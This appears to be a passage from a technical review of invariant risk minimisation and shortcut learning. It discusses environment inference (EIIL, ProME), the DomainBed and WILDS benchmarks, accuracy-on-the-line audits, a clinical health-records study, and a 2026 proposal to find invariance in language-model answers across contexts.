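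If the reference model on Waterbirds used only the background, the best split would put the 4,555 matching pictures in one environment and the 240 mismatched ones in the other. The background would predict the label perfectly in the first and always wrongly in the second. If the reference model relied on the bird instead, the same procedure would make the bird seem unstable and favour the background. EIIL therefore assumes that an ordinary model learns the shortcut first.

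Some such assumption is unavoidable. Suppose two bits each match the label 85% of the time in the pooled data, with independent errors. In one world, the first bit matches the label 85% of the time in both of two equally common environments, while the second matches it 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. In another world, the bits swap roles. The pooled data have exactly the same distribution in both worlds, so no algorithm given only inputs and labels can identify the invariant bit, even with unlimited examples. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the earlier result that learning invariance when the environments are not given requires extra information or an explicit inductive bias.

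In their comparison, EIIL has 78.7% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, only about 4 points above ERM. XRM, which infers groups without group labels and passes them to group DRO, has 88.1%.

### ProME

The environments in EIIL come from a separate reference model, and they may suit that model's features better than those of the network being trained. ProME takes them from an earlier stage of the same network:

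1. Train briefly with ERM. Each class has a *prototype*, the average direction of its examples' representations, and the classifier picks the nearer prototype.
2. Give every example a margin, which is its cosine similarity to its own class's prototype minus its similarity to the other one.
3. Split the training data at the median margin into two environments, and continue training with both the IRMv1 and the V-REx penalty.
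4. Freeze several saved versions of the network, fit a new last layer to each on group-labelled validation data, and keep the version with the highest worst-group accuracy.

The standard version makes the split once, after the first step. Only a variant, ProME-Refresh, rebuilds the environments as the representation changes.

Wang and colleagues prove that pictures which contradict the shortcut have lower margins if the first step learns the shortcut and other variation is small enough. On Waterbirds, they report that such pictures make up 68% of the low-margin environment and 1% of the high-margin one. These figures can't describe the training data, which has only 240 such pictures, at most 10% of an environment containing half the training set. They presumably refer to test pictures, which the accompanying plots use. Even if the split put all 240 training pictures in the low-margin environment,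 the background would still match the bird about 90% of the time there, compared with 100% in the other environment. Birds that are hard to recognise also get low margins, so the split can make the bird itself look less stable.

ProME's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 93.1%, compared with 92.9% for last-layer retraining alone. On CelebA, the figures are 89.3% and 88.3%. The gain is larger on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, where ProME reaches 78.7% and last-layer retraining alone reaches 70.1%. But the figures for other methods come from their own papers, which used different training setups.

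The controlled comparison on Waterbirds is more informative. Each row changes one part of the first three steps:

| Version | Before the new last layer | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Margins from the network itself | 78.9% | 90.3% |
| Training losses instead of margins | 81.2% | 91.6% |
| Margins from a separate frozen model | 69.0% | 90.6% |
| No invariance penalty | 73.0% | 90.7% |

The penalty adds about 6 points before the last layer changes. Afterwards, the version without the penalty does just as well, so the inferred environments seem to have improved the classifier and not the features. On CivilComments, too, the versions end up within 0.34 points of one another, in a run with shorter training, so the advantage over earlier methods there must come mostly from something other than the environments.

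The group-labelled validation data matter far more. Training the new last layer on balanced training pictures instead lowers accuracy on Waterbirds from 92.5% to 73.8%. The drop is less than 2 points on CelebA, whose smallest training group has 1,387 pictures, compared with 56 in Waterbirds. ProME learns the representation without group labels, but it needs them to train the last layer, which is the step that produces most of the result.

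The 2026 comparison uses a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, as Kirichenko and colleagues did in 2022. Its scores therefore measure progress in training methods on an old network. They do not show how much of the problem remains in image models with much broader pretraining.

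## Benchmarks built from natural domains

Waterbirds contains a deliberate shortcut, but when the environments are hospitals, cameras or drawing styles, nobody knows in advance which features are variant. Researchers in *domain generalisation*, who call environments domains, test their methods on datasets with environments like these. On such datasets, IRM has shown little of the advantage it had on coloured digits.

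### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four researchers who had proposed IRM, ran a large comparison called DomainBed (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2021). Earlier papers had used different networks, datasets and tuning rules, so readers couldn't tell whether a new method was better or just better tuned.

They trained 58,000 models, covering 14 algorithms and seven image datasets. Two of the datasets are versions of MNIST, one with coloured digits and one with rotated digits. The other five are natural, meaning that nobody designed the shift. PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet vary the style of the picture, VLCS combines four collections of photographs, and Terra Incognita has wildlife photographs from cameras in different places. For each dataset, they held out each domain in turn for testing and trained on the rest. They tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for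 each algorithm and test domain, and repeated the whole study three times. The network was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, except on the digits.

Someone then has to choose among the 20 settings, and they compared three rules:

- *Training-domain validation* picks the setting with the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the training domains.
- *Leave-one-domain-out validation* trains without one of the training domains, tests on that domain, and picks the setting with the best average over all such trials.
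- *Test-domain validation* uses examples from the test domain itself. They call this rule an oracle and don't accept it as valid benchmarking. It sees only the final version of each model.

These are the average test accuracies over the seven datasets:

| Selection rule | ERM | IRM | V-REx | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain | 66.6% | 65.4% | 65.6% | 67.5% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.2% | 62.0% | 60.6% | 65.0% |
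| Test-domain | 68.7% | 66.9% | 68.2% | 69.2% |

CORAL, which matches the mean and covariance of the features across domains, had the highest average under every rule. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no algorithm beat ERM by more than one point, although in their own figures CORAL led it by 1.8 points under the second rule. They found no statistically significant improvement over ERM. Their ERM models also slightly outperformed the best published results on four of the datasets, averaging 81.9% against 81.6%.

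The averages for IRM combine very different results:

| Dataset | ERM, training-domain rule | IRM, training-domain rule | ERM, test-domain rule | IRM, test-domain rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 51.5% | 52.0% | 57.8% | 67.7% |
| Rotated digits | 98.0% | 97.7% | 97.8% | 97.5% |
| VLCS | 77.5% | 78.5% | 77.6% | 76.9% |
| PACS | 85.5% | 83.5% | 86.7% | 84.5% |
| Office-Home | 66.5% | 64.3% | 66.4% | 63.0% |
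| Terra Incognita | 46.1% | 47.6% | 53.0% | 50.5% |
| DomainNet | 40.9% | 33.9% | 41.3% | 28.0% |

IRM beats ERM by a large margin only on the coloured digits, and only when the settings are chosen using examples from the test domain. With settings chosen this way, IRM does worse than ERM on all five natural datasets. When the settings are chosen using examples from the training domains instead, most of IRM's deficit comes from DomainNet, and without that dataset the two methods' averages differ by only about a quarter of a point.

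Even a tie with ERM is weaker evidence than it looks, because the hyperparameter search may have switched off the method's penalty. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that most of the algorithms have settings at which they behave like ERM, such as a penalty weight of zero.

They limit their claim to the networks, datasets and search they used, and leave readers to judge how relevant these are. The ResNet-50 is now an old network, so the figures don't show how IRM compares with ERM on the much larger pretrained models of 2026.

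### WILDS

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, which introduced DomainBed, questions whether the benchmark's datasets are realistic. It points out that someone who wants to classify cartoons would simply collect and label a few. It suggests medical images from different hospitals as a more realistic test.

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled a benchmark of shifts that occur in practice. It has ten datasets, according to *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025). Two of them show how much the kind of shift can differ:

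- Camelyon17 has medical images from different hospitals. The domain changes between training and test, and the usual score is accuracy on the new domain.
- FMoW has satellite images from different regions and years. The test images come from a different period, and the score is accuracy in the worst region.

IRM addresses the first kind of shift more directly. Low accuracy in one region of FMoW might come from a shortcut, but it might also come from having few training images of that region, which an invariance penalty can't fix. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), which uses both FMoW and Camelyon17, describes its results on Camelyon17 as noisy, so a small difference between two methods on that dataset means little.

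### Whether natural domains vary a shortcut

Benchmark scores show that a method failed to improve on ERM but not why, a limitation criticised in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2022). The DomainBed results are compatible with several explanations.

The domains may not change the relation that IRM checks. In the 2020 preprint of the DomainBed paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz wrote that, outside the coloured digits, the domain changes the distribution of images but probably carries no information about how an image maps to its label. For example, a sketch of a dog would be labelled a dog in any collection. If so, this is covariate shift, under which ERM and IRM converge to the same predictor.

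PACS, VLCS and Office-Home also have only four domains each, which leaves three for training, whereas the linear Gaussian model requires more environments than there are variant features. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* adds that the shortcuts in coloured digits, CelebA and Waterbirds have few dimensions and shift strongly. Shifts like those in DomainBed are subtle and have many dimensions, which can weaken the conditions under which fast methods work. The large gains in constructed text environments, where researchers deliberately varied a known word, are consistent with this.

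A strongly varying shortcut still doesn't guarantee a large gain. The same 2026 paper has a version of Colored MNIST with these test accuracies:

| Training examples | ERM | IRM | Model trained on grey pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 69.0% | 72.0% | 82.0% |
| 2,000 | 90.0% | 91.0% | 93.0% |

The grey model's 93% accuracy suggests that shape predicts the label much better here than in the 2019 version, where a quarter of the labels were wrong. ERM then gains less by relying on colour, so there is less for IRM to correct.

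### Whether a useful invariant representation exists

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask why we should expect a network trained only on photographs to classify cartoons. IRM's assumption fails, and no penalty can help, if photographs and cartoons share no features that predict the label in the same way.

The "cheating" experiment by Rosenfeld and colleagues suggests that ERM's features mostly contain the information needed to classify images from a new domain, but it doesn't establish that those features are invariant. A classifier fitted to all the domains at once can use one feature for sketches and another for photographs, as long as the representation also encodes which kind of picture the input is.

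### Whether optimisation is to blame

The DomainNet results are the best evidence of a training problem. IRM scored 7 points below ERM there, although a penalty weight near zero should have given about the same result as ERM. IRM's standard error over the three repetitions was 2.8 points, compared with 0.1 for ERM. Under the test-domain rule, which doesn't allow early stopping, IRM's accuracy fell further to 28.0%. This drop is consistent with a model that gets worse as training continues, but with a standard error of 5.1 points, it could also be due to chance.

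With frozen features, by contrast, IRM performed about as well as ERM on DomainNet. This suggests that IRM's poor performance comes from training the whole network under the penalty. The penalty may not be the only cause, because group DRO, which has no penalty, also scored only 33.3% on DomainNet (standard error 0.2).

Poor optimisation is a weaker explanation for the results on the other natural datasets. IRM's standard errors there are mostly below one point, and it sometimes scores higher than ERM and sometimes lower.

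### Whether pretrained features are enough

When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used ERM to train a ResNet-50 instead of the smaller ResNet-18, with the same data augmentation, average accuracy on the five natural datasets rose from 58.0% to 63.3%. This gain is larger than any they found from changing the algorithm. They suspect that, among models pretrained on ImageNet, accuracy in new domains depends mainly on how accurate the model was on ImageNet. The success of last-layer retraining on Waterbirds also relied heavily on ImageNet features.

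Pretraining makes it harder to say whether a domain is new. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) notes that the task's standard definition requires an unseen test domain but doesn't address pretrained weights. A network pretrained on ImageNet has already learned from a huge number of labelled photographs. In PACS, ERM classifies 97.2% of images correctly when photographs are the hidden domain and 79.3% when sketches are. The 2024 version of the paper recommends starting from self-supervised weights, which are learned without labels, and testing each model on several domains.

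Better features have helped more than invariance penalties, but they are not enough on their own. ERM with the larger network still misclassifies more than half the images on Terra Incognita and DomainNet.

### Whether the benchmark rewards invariance

On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate on the training distribution are also more accurate on the shifted one. This pattern, called *accuracy on the line*, is surprising if shortcuts are common, because relying on a shortcut should raise accuracy on the training distribution and lower it on the shifted one. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) attribute the pattern to flaws in the benchmarks. They argue that a test must include a shift in the shortcut that harms models relying on it. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for this, and report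 that accuracy on the line disappears when the conditions hold.

A simplified version of the coloured digits shows why a shift in the shortcut isn't sufficient. (The calculation is new here and is not the paper's general condition.) Shape is right 75% of the time everywhere, and colour is right 85% of the time in training. Suppose a classifier follows colour on a share $s$ of the pictures and shape on the others. If colour is right with probability $c$ in the test, the accuracies are

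$$0.75 + 0.10\,s \ \text{ in training}, \qquad 0.75 + (c - 0.75)\,s \ \text{ in the test}.$$

At $c = 0.8$, colour has become less reliable, so IRM would classify it as variant. But a model that relies entirely on colour still scores 80%, while the invariant model scores 75%. Test accuracy falls as $s$ rises only if $c$ is below 0.75. On a benchmark with a milder shift, the shortcut model scores higher than the invariant one, and it will also be more accurate in deployment as long as deployment resembles that test.

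*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* audits leading datasets and reports that most still show accuracy on the line, which suggests that they are unsuitable for measuring robustness to shortcuts. A few are suitable. For future benchmarks, the paper recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change how the data arise.

The audit is a good reason not to judge IRM's principle by DomainBed. But accuracy on the line is an imperfect diagnostic, because it also depends on the choice of models. In the example above, if every model follows colour on 20% of pictures and the models differ only in how well they recognise shape, training and test accuracy rise together even at $c = 0.1$, although the reversal of colour lowers each model's accuracy by 15 points.

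*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the pattern can also arise from averaging over different kinds of test example. Suppose that colour predicts the label correctly 60% of the time in 55% of the test pictures and always in the rest. It is then right 78% of the time overall, so relying on it raises the total score while lowering accuracy on more than half of the pictures. The paper's method, OODSelect, searches standard test sets for such subsets. It found some, occasionally containing over half of the test set, in which higher accuracy on the training distribution predicts lower test accuracy. Such a search would find some subsets by chance, so it matters that the ones described in the paper are semantically coherent.

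In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen also disputes the growing assumption that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accurate performance in deployment. He says that some critical situations require more robustness to spurious correlations.

### Measuring invariance directly

Test accuracy is at best an indirect measure of whether a representation is invariant. Tang and Liu observe that no accepted direct measure exists, and propose one. For two environments $e$ and $e'$, let

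$$q_\Phi(e, e') = \mathbb{E}_{e'}\big[\,\mathbb{E}(Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'}))\,\rho(X^{e'})\,\big],$$

where $\rho$ is the ratio of an input's probability density in $e$ to its density in $e'$. The weights $\rho$ make the inputs from $e'$ resemble those from $e$. If the expected label given $\Phi$ is the same in both environments, $q_\Phi(e,e')$ equals the average label in $e$, which is $q_\Phi(e,e)$. Their criterion adds up the squared differences over all pairs of environments and divides by the same sum for the unprocessed input. A lower value should mean a more invariant representation.

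The estimator has a flaw, however. It replaces the conditional expectations with the outputs of a single fitted predictor $f$. But for any $f$ whatsoever,

$$\mathbb{E}_{e'}[f(X)\,\rho(X)] = \mathbb{E}_e[f(X)],$$

because that is what reweighting does. With exact density ratios and unlimited data, the numerator and the denominator are therefore both zero, whether or not the representation is invariant. On real data, the estimate would reflect sampling noise and errors in the estimated ratios. (This objection follows from the formulas and isn't in the paper.)

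### Four hospital systems

*Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tested an invariance penalty on health records. Hospitals differ in which tests they order and how they document care, and a model can learn these habits instead of the patient's condition. Zhang and Li trained models on three hospital systems and tested them on a fourth. The models predicted death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and acute deterioration within 48 hours.

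Their main measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome gets a higher risk score than one who doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Model | Training hospitals | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised training | 0.865 | 0.819 |
| Pretraining on masked records, then fine-tuning | 0.861 | 0.812 |
| Full method | 0.867 | 0.842 |
| Full method without the invariance penalty | – | 0.834 |
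| Full method without the adversarial term | – | 0.831 |

The ordinary model loses 0.046 at the new hospital, and the full method recovers half of that. Adding the invariance penalty to the adversarial term contributes 0.008. Pretraining on masked records didn't help, which is evidence against the idea that pretraining alone solves the problem, though these models had only about 40 million parameters.

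The fourth hospital's patients may be harder to predict, so the drop doesn't have to come from hospital habits. Because no model was trained there, the figures can't show how much of the loss was avoidable. Zhang and Li don't name the hospitals, and they report neither error bars nor separate results for the three tasks. A difference of 0.008 on one held-out hospital is therefore weak evidence.

The penalty is also not IRMv1's. With $w_e^*$ for the best linear classifier in environment $e$, it is

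$$\sum_{e,e'} \|w_e^* - w_{e'}^*\|^2.$$

Doubling every feature halves each $w_e^*$, which cuts this penalty to a quarter without changing any prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues had rejected a similar distance penalty in 2019 and used the gradient instead.

The adversarial term trains the representation so that a second classifier can't identify the hospital. Accuracy at identifying the hospital fell from 72.1% with ordinary training to 39.7% with the term. Zhang and Li say that this makes the features independent of the hospital *given the outcome*, but the second classifier isn't given the outcome, so the term enforces marginal matching, which makes the features independent of the hospital overall. If one hospital treats sicker patients, marginal matching also removes real information about risk, as in the toxin example.

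### Lopez-Paz's assessment in 2026

In November 2026, Lopez-Paz called the evidence for IRM over ERM limited and cited DomainBed among his reasons. He attributes this to the difficulty of the optimisation problem and to the labels. A label gives only a few bits of information per example, which leaves the choice between invariant and spurious mechanisms severely underdetermined.

The point about labels fits some failures better than others. When the invariant features are fully informative, a classifier that uses the shortcut and one that doesn't can give the same answers throughout training, and a richer output might distinguish them. But in the Gaussian model with too few environments, IRM chooses the wrong predictor even with unlimited labels, because the environments don't distinguish the candidates.

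His proposal is to look for invariance in the answers of a language model, with the context of a question in the role of the environment:

1. Take a question and ask the model which perspectives or irrelevant factors could change the answer.
2. Have it answer the question from each of those perspectives, with its reasoning if available.
3. Ask it what is invariant across the answers, and return that.
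4. Optionally, fine-tune the model on the question and the invariant answer.

For a set of symptoms, the perspectives might be those of a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist. Self-consistency, an existing technique, samples several answers in one context and takes a majority vote. Lopez-Paz instead varies the context and keeps only what the answers share. If the answers share nothing, the model should decline to answer.

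He expects this to work better than IRM because text can expose the mechanism behind an answer. The label "waterbird" doesn't show what the classifier relied on, whereas a written explanation might mention the water in the background. He acknowledges that this helps only if the explanation is faithful to how the model reached its answer.

The proposal is a sketch, and the paper has no experiments. IRM compares predictions with true labels in each environment, while this procedure only compares answers with one another, so it would accept a falsehood that the model repeats in every context. Lopez-Paz concedes that contexts generated by one model are not independent sources and can't expose errors shared by its whole training corpus. Finding those errors would require other models, retrieved documents or real-world experiments. Too many contexts could also leave a common core with no content,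 much like the constant representation that satisfies IRM's constraint.

He names the scaling hypothesis as the main objection to his view. It holds that enough data would cover every correlation in every environment, so a model wouldn't need a separate principle of invariance. He replies that new environments keep appearing, so any deployed model will partly be working outside its training distribution.
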